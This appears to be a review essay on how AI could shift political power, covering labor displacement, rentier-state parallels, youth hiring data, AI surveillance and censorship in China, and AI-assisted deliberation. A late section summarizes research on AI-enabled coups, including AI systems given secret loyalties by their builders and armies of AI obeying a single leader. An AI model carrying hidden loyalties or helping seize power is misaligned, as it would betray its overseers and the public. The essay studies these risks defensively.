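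The fifth premise is a response to the objection that governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Such payments would solve the economic problem, but people would depend on the government for their living, and it would no longer need revenue from them. Companies that profited from automation could also spend some of their gains on lobbying against attempts to slow it.

History gives the first two premises some support, but the third is much harder to test. Kulveit and colleagues say people overlook the influence they have simply by being needed because they have never seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody knows how much of people's influence depends on being needed. The last two premises also assume that efforts to resist mostly fail, which is the kind of assumption Jedlička criticizes.

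### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, in which powerful people remain in charge of the AI, at least at first. They say states and large companies look after ordinary people because these people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they affect whether the powerful keep their power, through votes or credible threats. AI that could do nearly all work would remove the financial reason.

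Drago and Laine expect automation to affect the youngest office workers first. They imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's job faster and better for $10,000 a year. Most companies would be reluctant to fire people at once, so they would begin by hiring fewer beginners. As the technology improved, they would cut junior jobs, then middle management, and eventually most senior posts.

Drago and Laine question the common reply that people will always want humans in some jobs, such as teaching. They accept that parents would want human teachers, but doubt that anyone with money would have a reason to fund the schools. A state educates children partly because educated adults pay more tax. If it collected its revenue from AI companies instead, better schools would not increase that revenue.

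They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5 percent of revenue in the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. But Norway is a stable democracy with generous public services, so revenue sources alone do not determine how a government treats its people.

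### A scenario of extreme inequality

Carvalho's essay *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), from Oxford's economics department, examines a scenario he considers unlikely but catastrophic. It involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that performs as well as any human across a wide range of mental tasks. He describes three ways AGI could do far more damage than earlier automation.

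Automation could concentrate ownership in AI companies. Governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals might exempt these companies from normal rules. The companies could then buy up energy, transport and other industries and become partners of the security services. They could even halt production across a country by cutting off its access to AI, a power that workers now have through national strikes and would lose once AI replaced them.

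Carvalho also expects elites to lose interest in public education, income support and democracy once they no longer need a large population to produce goods or fight wars. They might live apart from everyone else and see no reason to share anything.

Finally, Carvalho suggests that people could become less capable, because competition with AI could discourage them from learning difficult skills and leave them with fewer successful people to imitate. AI would then overtake them sooner, and he thinks GDP might shrink dramatically as a result. Economists, by contrast, often assume that humans will always find something they are relatively good at. Kulveit and colleagues differ from Carvalho on GDP, describing an economy that could look healthy while people lost control of it.

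Carvalho's closest historical comparison is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. That history shows that a people can lose its livelihood, institutions and sense of purpose together, but colonizers also brought disease and took land by force, so it is poor evidence about the effects of automation alone. The essay is more useful for identifying what to watch, such as how hard it is for competitors to catch up with the leading AI companies. Extreme concentration of ownership depends on that difficulty, though Carvalho says his other two mechanisms do not.

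### What oil-rich states suggest

Rentier states may be the closest existing parallel to a state that lives on AI profits. They get most of their income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing their people. Drago and Laine base much of their argument on this comparison.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested three reasons. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for security forces, and it can bring growth without the education and new kinds of work that often make people demand a say in politics.

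Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil-rich countries may differ from others in lasting ways that also affect democracy, such as their history or earlier institutions. Haber and Menaldo therefore used much longer historical records to study what happened within each country as its reliance on resources changed. They found no link between growing reliance and authoritarian rule, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

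Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries from foreign companies, which had until then kept much of the profit. If they are right, the political effects of AI wealth could depend on whether governments or private companies collect it. If an AI company kept most of its profits, the government would still need taxpayers, although the company might gain a great deal of influence over it.

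Rulers with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and one autocrat has ruled each for most of the time since. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept most of the money.

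Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how threatened rulers feel. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the early 1970s and had good reason to win people over. This fits the idea that rulers make concessions when revolt is likely enough, and it suggests that people who bring in little revenue can still have leverage. AI could weaken that leverage, because oil states still need people to run the wells, the army and the ministries, and a ruler with capable machines might need far fewer.

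### What has happened to jobs so far

None of these scenarios has happened. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on early effects in the United States. It analyzed payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample had risen by about 6 percent since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

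Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, but grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

The declines came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them. They occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was steady or growing where people use it more to support their own work. This resembles the start of the process that Drago and Laine predicted, but companies that stop hiring beginners do not necessarily go on to replace their managers. Employment grew among experienced workers in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through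 practice.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, which could mean that demand for graduates fell for some other reason, or that AI is particularly good at what graduates learn. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT was released. The gap is also larger in the payroll data, which overrepresent big companies, than in national surveys. But it kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remained when the researchers left out technology companies and accounted for remote work.

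French data show a similar change in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI could most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between companies that said they used AI intensively and other companies.

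Evidence from Canada points less clearly to an AI effect. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whatever an occupation's exposure to AI. The study could not separate the effects of AI from those of the post-pandemic recovery, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. According to MoneySense, a later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused a fall in youth hiring. The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed workers were having more trouble getting jobs in highly exposed occupations, while people who already had such jobs were about as likely to keep them as workers elsewhere. It measured this change from 2019, so some of it may have happened before generative AI was widely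 used.

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because companies' use of AI is still recent and modest. The studies so far do suggest that most people who had jobs before ChatGPT have kept the leverage their jobs give them. If AI has weakened anyone so far, it is probably people trying to start a career. Like the unemployed in Olson's account, they have no workplace in which to organize or strike.

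### Pay, profits and ownership

Employment alone doesn't fully measure workers' leverage, because people can keep their jobs and still receive a smaller share of what they produce. There is little sign of this yet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted employment rather than base pay, which excludes bonuses and company shares. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labor's share of US income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, through several earlier waves of automation.

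Steady or rising pay would not rule out a later collapse in wages. Kulveit and colleagues and Drago and Laine both use simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In one, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, because the remaining work becomes more valuable, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. In another, AI never masters a small share of tasks, and wages fall sharply but later recover. Long-term wages therefore depend heavily on whether there is still some work that machines cannot do, which cannot be predicted from current wages.

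If labor's share did fall from 60 to 30 percent, the economy would have to double in size for total pay to stay the same. Workers would then be no poorer, but owners would be much richer. Suppose the richest tenth of the population receives 30 percent of all pay and 80 percent of all income from property and shares. This group receives 50 percent of all income when labor's share is 60 percent (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 80) and 65 percent when labor's share is 30 percent (0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 80). If everyone owned an equal part of the companies, the same fall in labor's share would make incomes more equal.

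OpenAI was originally structured to distribute its profits above a certain limit to the world, but Drago and Laine noted in 2025 that the company was changing this structure. The gains from AI may not reach people through lower prices either. Genre and Parpais reported on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 companies in early 2026. The companies expected AI to raise productivity and moderately reduce employment over the next three years, but not to lower their prices significantly. If those expectations are correct, most of the gains will go to the companies' owners, their remaining staff or their suppliers, including AI companies.

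### Would people really lose their power?

One reply to these arguments is that voting rights and legal protections do not depend only on people's economic value. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies compete for their votes and governments pay them pensions. Drago and Laine themselves treat votes as a separate source of power. An elite that wanted to abolish elections would still have to defeat voters, courts and probably some of its own officials.

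Pensioners are an imperfect test, though, because they live among workers who still have leverage and who expect pensions of their own. Nobody has observed a democracy in which almost everyone lacks that leverage. Rights would be safest if people strengthened them while governments and employers still needed their work, so the speed of automation may matter as much as how far it eventually goes.

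Concessions could also become cheaper. If AI made the economy ten times larger, a government could give people everything they consume today, about 70 percent of present GDP, for 7 percent of the new total. Even rulers with little fear of revolt might pay that to avoid trouble. Drago and Laine worry that a country that did so would fall behind its rivals, but at 7 percent the disadvantage might be small. The cost would be higher if AI companies drove up the price of land and energy. The calculation also covers only material comfort, and a ruler who was happy to give people money might still refuse to give them any power.

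Cheap AI could also spread power instead of concentrating it. If many companies offered similar systems, none could charge much or threaten to cut off a country, and small businesses could do work that once required a large staff. Drago and Laine recommend building AI that makes people more productive and that individual users control. But having a capable AI system would not make a worker harder to replace if the employer owned an equally good one, and the owners of land, energy and computers could still collect much of the profit.

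The people who lose their jobs may also fight back effectively. AI threatens the jobs of many lawyers, programmers and managers, who tend to have savings, contacts and knowledge of how institutions work. Some already belong to professional associations. Pressure on governments has also worked before. Carvalho argues that advanced economies built their welfare states to stave off socialist revolution after industrialization had destroyed older ways of life. But those governments still needed workers and soldiers.

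Professionals would also have to organize before they lost most of their leverage, and many may not see the need. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 62 percent of respondents thought AI would have a major impact on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28 percent expected a major impact on themselves. Organizing can be harder still when employers cut jobs by hiring fewer people. A mass layoff creates a group of angry people who know one another, whereas graduates who were never hired are scattered and may each blame their own applications.

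## AI surveillance and automated force against protest

AI could weaken citizens even if it never took anyone's job, because a ruler who expects revolts to fail has less reason to make concessions. It could help the police identify people in crowds, read messages in bulk and find organizers before they have many followers, which would stop some protests from growing. It could also replace the police officers and soldiers who might refuse to attack a crowd. Economists have measured part of the effect of AI surveillance on protests in China, but the replacement of police and soldiers is still largely a prediction.

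### How fear of punishment stops a crowd

In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, one person at each, so everyone ends up rioting. If the police installed cameras that could identify everyone in the square, and fear of punishment raised every threshold above zero by one, the instigator would still act. But the person who used to need one companion would now need two, so nobody else would join, even with the same grievances as before.

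A small increase in thresholds can also greatly shrink a protest when thresholds follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, raising the average threshold from 25 to 27 percent of the population cuts the final crowd from nearly everyone to just under 4 percent.

Facial recognition could also take away protesters' safety in numbers. If the police can arrest only 100 people on the spot, each protester has a 10 percent chance of arrest in a crowd of 1,000 and a 1 percent chance in a crowd of 10,000. But if cameras can identify 60 percent of the faces in a crowd of any size, and the government can fine those people by post, each protester's risk of a fine stays at 60 percent however many others turn up.

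Police could also use AI to choose whom to arrest. Removing the person with threshold 20 from Granovetter's original crowd leaves 20 rioters, because the next person joins only after 21 others have. Arresting one person at random would leave about 50 rioters on average, while arresting the instigator would leave none. Police would need to know who is likely to act first, which they might try to infer from messages, friendships and past protests. In a larger crowd with several instigators, a single arrest would rarely have such a large effect.

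### Facial recognition in China

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combines news-based records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with a database of almost three million government purchasing contracts. Matching the contracts to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition companies showed which local security agencies had bought the technology and when. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

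Prefectures' security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were 0.20 standard deviations higher. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it.

An economic slump or some other local problem might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore also looked at unrest predicted by the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people protest on a given day, especially when there is unrest elsewhere in the country, but it has no obvious direct effect on what the police buy months later. An algorithm selected the most useful predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations. With this method, the estimated effect on purchases rose to between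 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. But this estimate depended partly on how the algorithm randomly divided the data, and the median across 100 random divisions was 0.24.

It is harder to tell whether the technology reduces unrest. Places with more unrest buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead compared the effect of weather that encourages unrest across prefectures that already owned different amounts of the technology. In a prefecture with an average amount, a one standard deviation change toward such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the same change raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced the weather's effect by more than half.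 Cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no comparable effect, which counts against the explanation that prefectures that buy a lot of AI are better run. A history of unrest did not explain the result either.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the main estimate, runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The technology was also not assigned at random, so prefectures that bought more of it might have been cracking down in other ways that the data missed. Because the records of unrest come from news reports, the technology could appear to prevent protests if it only helped officials keep them out of the news. The results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which probably face different levels of censorship, so censorship is unlikely to explain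 the whole effect.

Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The researchers do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Within two years of winning a security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49 percent, and some of these were for commercial customers. This is a reinforcing feedback, since unrest leads the government to buy technology that makes later unrest less likely, and the purchases help companies develop more of it.

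### What Chinese censors delete

A government can also keep people from finding out that others are ready to act. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected more than 11 million posts from almost 1,400 Chinese websites and checked repeatedly which ones disappeared. During sudden bursts of discussion about protests and other events that might lead to collective action, the share of posts censors deleted was 27 percentage points higher than at other times. That share was 1 point lower during bursts about government policy and 4 points lower during bursts about other news.

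Censors also deleted posts that were not hostile to the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a rumor that iodized salt protects against radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province, and censors deleted many posts about it. They also deleted posts on a local website supporting Chen Fei, an environmental activist, even though the central government supported him too. King and colleagues think they did this because he had a record of organizing people. This kind of censorship prevents common knowledge. People could read that thousands of others despised a local official, but they could not read that those people were gathering outside the official's office.

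For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) submitted 1,200 posts of their own to 100 Chinese social media sites, so that they could detect any that were blocked before publication. Some posts were about current events involving collective action, such as a village protest over farmland that officials had taken for a golf course. These posts were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other events. Whether a post supported or criticized the government made no clear difference.

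Other researchers think this conclusion goes too far. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the posts in the 2013 study appeared while the government was asking for criticism of its proposals. Censors may tolerate criticism that officials requested but delete other criticism. *Dilemma of Criticism* also cites research suggesting that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The experiment is better evidence than the 2013 study because the researchers chose what to post, but it covered only four collective action events over a few months.

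AI could make this kind of censorship much cheaper. In the experiment, automatic filters held back 40 percent of the posts for review, but they relied on keywords and were poor at recognizing posts about collective action, so people had to correct their mistakes. Internet users also replaced banned words with others that looked or sounded similar, such as "river crab" for the official slogan "harmonious society." King and colleagues estimated that social media companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors. At ten seconds per post, a person would need about 2,800 hours to read a million posts. Modern language models can often interpret jokes and context, so a government could probably do the same work with far fewer people. However, both studies predate these models, and neither measured whether deleting posts prevented protests.

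### What rulers may fail to see

King and colleagues suggest that Chinese leaders gain from allowing some criticism because they learn from it which local officials are corrupt or incompetent. A government that frightens people into silence loses this information. Surveillance can also lead more people to hide their political views, a habit that Kuran called preference falsification and used to explain surprise revolutions.

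Suppose 60 percent of a population opposes the government, and one in five opponents says so online. An AI system that takes posts at face value will count 12 percent of the population as opponents. If new surveillance then scares half of those who post into silence, the count will fall to 6 percent, and the government will appear to be growing more popular. A ruler who believed this might provoke a revolt by raising prices or cutting wages.

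AI may also reduce the problem. People find it harder to hide their private messages, friendships and phone locations than their opinions when a pollster asks. Such data could help the police find likely protesters, but would be less useful for predicting a revolution, because some people may not know what they would do until others act.

### Chilling effects and backlash

A chilling effect occurs when people give up a lawful activity because they fear being watched or punished. Research in democracies has mostly studied milder activities than protest. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government. Reading an encyclopedia carries little risk, so the decline suggests that even fairly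 vague fears can change behavior. But someone who avoids an article about terrorism might still attend a march with friends.

Surveillance can also provoke the people it is supposed to deter. In March 2025, Hungary passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify attendees. That June, an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 people marched in Budapest, far more than at any previous Budapest Pride. The police later said they would not penalize people for attending. The threat may have kept some people at home, but it also turned the march into a protest against the government. The large turnout then made mass punishment politically difficult.

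Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* describes how violence against peaceful protesters can backfire by bringing more people into a movement, dividing the government's supporters and drawing condemnation from other countries. This backlash is less likely when few people notice the repression. Soldiers firing into a square can create martyrs, but there is much less to film if the government quietly detains 20 organizers the week before or blocks their train tickets.

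Protesters adapt as well. In Hong Kong in 2019, they covered their faces, hid behind umbrellas, pointed lasers at cameras and paid cash for train tickets so that the authorities couldn't trace them. The government responded by banning masks at protests. These precautions help people who have already decided to protest, but they also make protesting more trouble, which could deter the hesitant people a movement needs to grow.

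The law can limit surveillance where courts are independent enough to enforce it. The European Union's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as preventing a terrorist attack or finding a missing person. Its rules for searching recorded footage are looser, and a protester may be just as afraid of being identified the next day. The Act also does not cover systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes (Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, *Trustworthy AI and Democracy*, 2026). A government that calls protesters a security threat could try to use that exemption.

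### When soldiers refuse to shoot

If people protest despite surveillance, the government may depend on police and soldiers to stop them. Stephan and Chenoweth found that major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for violent ones. Part of their explanation is that soldiers and officials are more willing to abandon a government when protesters don't threaten their lives.

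Military defection seems to matter a great deal. *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics* (Nepstad, 2016) reports that Chenoweth and Stephan later found civil resistance was 46 times more likely to bring about regime change if the military defected. The figure makes more sense as a comparison of odds than of probabilities. A campaign with a 20 percent chance of success without defection has odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives 11.5 to 1, or a 92 percent chance. Some of this association probably arises because soldiers have good reason to desert a government that already looks doomed.

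Soldiers and police can resist orders without mutinying. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk their duties, criticize the regime or withdraw support from it. Desertion and switching sides were more likely during violent campaigns. Replacing soldiers and police with machines would remove quieter forms of refusal, such as firing over people's heads or pretending to have failed to find them.

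Soldiers who refuse to protect a ruler do not necessarily hand power to the protesters. In Madagascar, young people began protesting over water and electricity shortages on September 25, 2025. In October, soldiers from an elite army unit called CAPSAT publicly joined them and urged the security forces to "refuse orders to shoot," and the president reportedly fled the country soon afterward, according to DW's *Madagascar* (2025) and other DW coverage. The army then announced that it had taken power, while the presidency denounced a coup, as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

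Rulers try to prevent such refusals by filling the security forces with people personally loyal to them. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* argues that these forces are more likely to repress protests, and that people are less likely to start a major nonviolent uprising against such rulers. It also points out that close supporters, not protesters, overthrow most dictators. So even a ruler who does not fear protests has a reason to want forces that his generals and ministers cannot turn against him.

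### Automated forces and AI-enabled coups

Autonomous weapons and AI officials could provide such forces. Suppose a government needs 60 of its 100 security units to put down an uprising, and half of the human units refuse to take part. Only 50 units are available, so the crackdown fails. If machines replace 40 of the units and half of the remaining 60 human units refuse, the government has 70 units and can go ahead. In general, if machines make up a share a of the forces and a share d of the human units refuse:

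Share of forces available = a + (1 − a)(1 − d)

Once machines make up 60 percent of the forces, the government can go ahead even if every human unit refuses.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could help a small group seize power in a democracy as well as keep a dictator in office. Someone attempting a coup has always needed cooperation from many people, any of whom might refuse or warn others. AI could remove that need in three ways. A head of state or military leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone who helps build AI systems could give them secret loyalties that remain undetected after governments and armies adopt the systems. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

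No one has carried out a coup like this, and the argument assumes more capable and independent machines than today's armies rely on. Drones still need people to repair them, supply them and choose their missions, and those people can refuse to work or sabotage the equipment. The formula also ignores that mutinous human units may fight the machines. A force that obeys a single set of commands would tempt rivals to steal its access codes, so a cautious ruler might keep several separate forces, as many dictators do now.

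Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend designing AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, having independent experts check them for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems. A machine that reliably refused illegal orders could be a better safeguard than a conscript who might be shot for disobeying. But a ruler who controlled the courts could make an attack on protesters legal, and one who controlled the machine's training could train it not to refuse. Governments would have to adopt these safeguards before automating much of their armies, while human soldiers could still refuse to help remove the safeguards.

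## How AI can help people organize and agree

AI makes many parts of organizing easier. For example, a residents' group can use a language model to read a million public comments, just as a censor can use one to read a million posts. In some experiments, AI has also helped people with opposing views find common ground. Whether these uses reduce conflict depends on who is organizing, what they want and who runs the software.

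### Cheaper organizing

Before a group can petition or bargain, someone has to find people with the same problem, sometimes across languages, learn what the law allows, and write a proposal the others will accept. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) describes 50 cases from 22 countries in which governments and civic groups used AI for this kind of work. Summarizing large numbers of comments, answering citizens' questions and translating were especially common.

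The political scientist David Altman expects legal drafting to change the most. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), he argues that one motivated person with a good AI subscription can now write a law that could survive a court challenge, which used to take a team of lawyers. Organizers can also use AI to decide which streets volunteers should visit and when. AI also makes it cheaper to monitor officials. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) gives the example of Rosie, software that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to flag suspicious expense claims by members of parliament.

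AI can sometimes solve the free-rider problem by reducing the work needed to organize. Suppose starting a tenants' association takes 100 hours and the most willing tenant would give only 20, so nobody starts it. If AI cuts the work to 15 hours, that tenant will do it alone, even if none of the neighbors help. Saving work doesn't solve the problem for a rent strike, which still needs many people to take a risk.

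### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help people with different views find common ground. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran experiments with 5,734 UK residents, mostly in groups of five. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in these steps:

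1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from the opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. The system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election and choose which statements to show the group.
5. Participants rank the statements themselves, then privately criticize the winner.
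6. The system writes revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and participants rank those too.
7. Participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The voting rule keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Otherwise, a one-sided statement could beat two similar compromises.

In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member acted as the mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that AI can outdo an experienced negotiator.

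The participants' own views also converged. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of an issue from the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scored 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves it by 40 points, so this rise is equivalent to one such change in every five discussions. People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. But when groups preferred the human mediator's statement, their views seemed to converge about as much as with the machine's, so the benefit may come from mediation in general. AI's advantage would then be that it writes a statement in seconds and could serve many groups at once.

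The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 percent of participants on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. In a trial with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, views shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 percent, but views on Brexit did not change.

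Participants also learned which statement their group had ranked highest. This helps create the common knowledge that private chatbot conversations lack. But the participants had no joint task to carry out afterward, and the machine did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

### Later trials of AI mediators

A live AI facilitator did less well. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide money among charities after five-minute text discussions. The AI did not significantly increase agreement. The median group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first discussion, which left little room for improvement. The task was also less contentious than immigration or Brexit.

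Participants preferred having an AI facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, but it did not make their contributions more equal. Facilitators also affected how the money was divided. With one type of facilitator, the Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points smaller than without AI. The transcripts suggest that facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. This analysis was exploratory, but it shows how a mediator that seems neutral could change a decision without anyone noticing.

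AI may be more useful before a discussion starts. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned some of 1,173 Americans to examine their own views with a chatbot before meeting in small groups. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those of people who did not reflect beforehand, and 0.27 higher than those of people who reflected without AI. The benefit was largest in groups that disagreed. The score covers behaviors such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments, so a group could score well without reaching agreement.

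*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) found that AI reduced negative emotion in personal disputes more than novice human mediators did. The evidence that it also led to better deals was only marginally significant.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes research in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were skeptical of the technology. If skeptics stay away, even a fair AI mediator will produce statements that leave out their views.

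Others object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason and speak for themselves. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a group statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement could still help them cooperate, since people can accept the result of a vote on a policy without agreeing about the policy itself.

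### Ranking by agreement across camps

Community Notes, a feature of X, has used a similar idea on a much larger scale. Users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. At first, X displayed a note if a large enough majority of raters found it helpful, so a camp with more raters could usually decide which notes appeared. In February 2022, X switched to a bridging algorithm, which favors notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful.

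The algorithm uses past ratings to estimate where each rater and each note lies on a scale of opinion. In simplified form, it assumes that:

Rating = baseline + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The last term accounts for people liking notes from their own side. A note needs a high helpfulness score, which measures the support that remains after the algorithm adjusts for this.

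Suppose 90 raters belong to camp A, with position 1, and 10 belong to camp B, with position −1. Let the baseline be 0.3.

| | Camp A who find it helpful | Camp B who find it helpful | All raters who find it helpful | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 100% | 20% | 92% | 0.3 |
| Bridging note | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.5 |

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) gives the thresholds as 84 percent under the old rule and a score of 0.40 under the new one. The old rule would therefore display only the partisan note, and the new rule only the bridging note.

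After the switch, negative interactions between contributors rose from 32 to 39 percent of the total, but contributors split less cleanly into two opposing groups. The pattern was similar among people who contributed both before and after the switch, so newcomers don't explain it. There was no control group, so another change on the platform at the time might explain it.

Community notes slow the spread of misleading posts. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 and compared those that received a note with similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, a post got 46 percent fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12 percent, because roughly three-quarters of the reposts had happened before the note appeared.

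Requiring agreement across camps also means that many false posts never get a visible note. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, sampled popular false claims about two hurricanes in 2024. Only 10 percent had a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear. Bridging is least effective when the camps disagree about the facts, even though a shared account of events would help most in those cases.

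### Letting AI agents take part for people

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and vote, which limits how many decisions they can take part in. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public website where AI agents do this work for them. An agent interviews its user, stores what it learns and periodically looks for discussions to join. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks possible group statements and sometimes proposes one. The user can correct any of this later, and a weekly email points out an action that may have misrepresented them.

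The site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions when the researchers analyzed it. Opinions were more alike when agents wrote them on their own (average similarity score 0.745) than when agents first interviewed the user about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer user profiles did not write more distinctive opinions.

Only 33 of the opinions in this comparison came from topic interviews, and users chose their own method. But the result suggests that the agents partly reflected the tendencies of their underlying models. If so, thousands of agents could agree to something that few of their users would have accepted. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, thinks agents that argue in place of participants harm dialogue, but it favors using AI for live translation and captions.

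### Bargaining through personal agents

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, proposes a more ambitious plan for such agents in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbor could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap. Under Krier's plan, everyone would have a personal agent that knew their preferences and could negotiate with millions of other agents. For example, a delivery company's agent might pay residents to let a diesel truck use their street, or choose another route if the price was too high.

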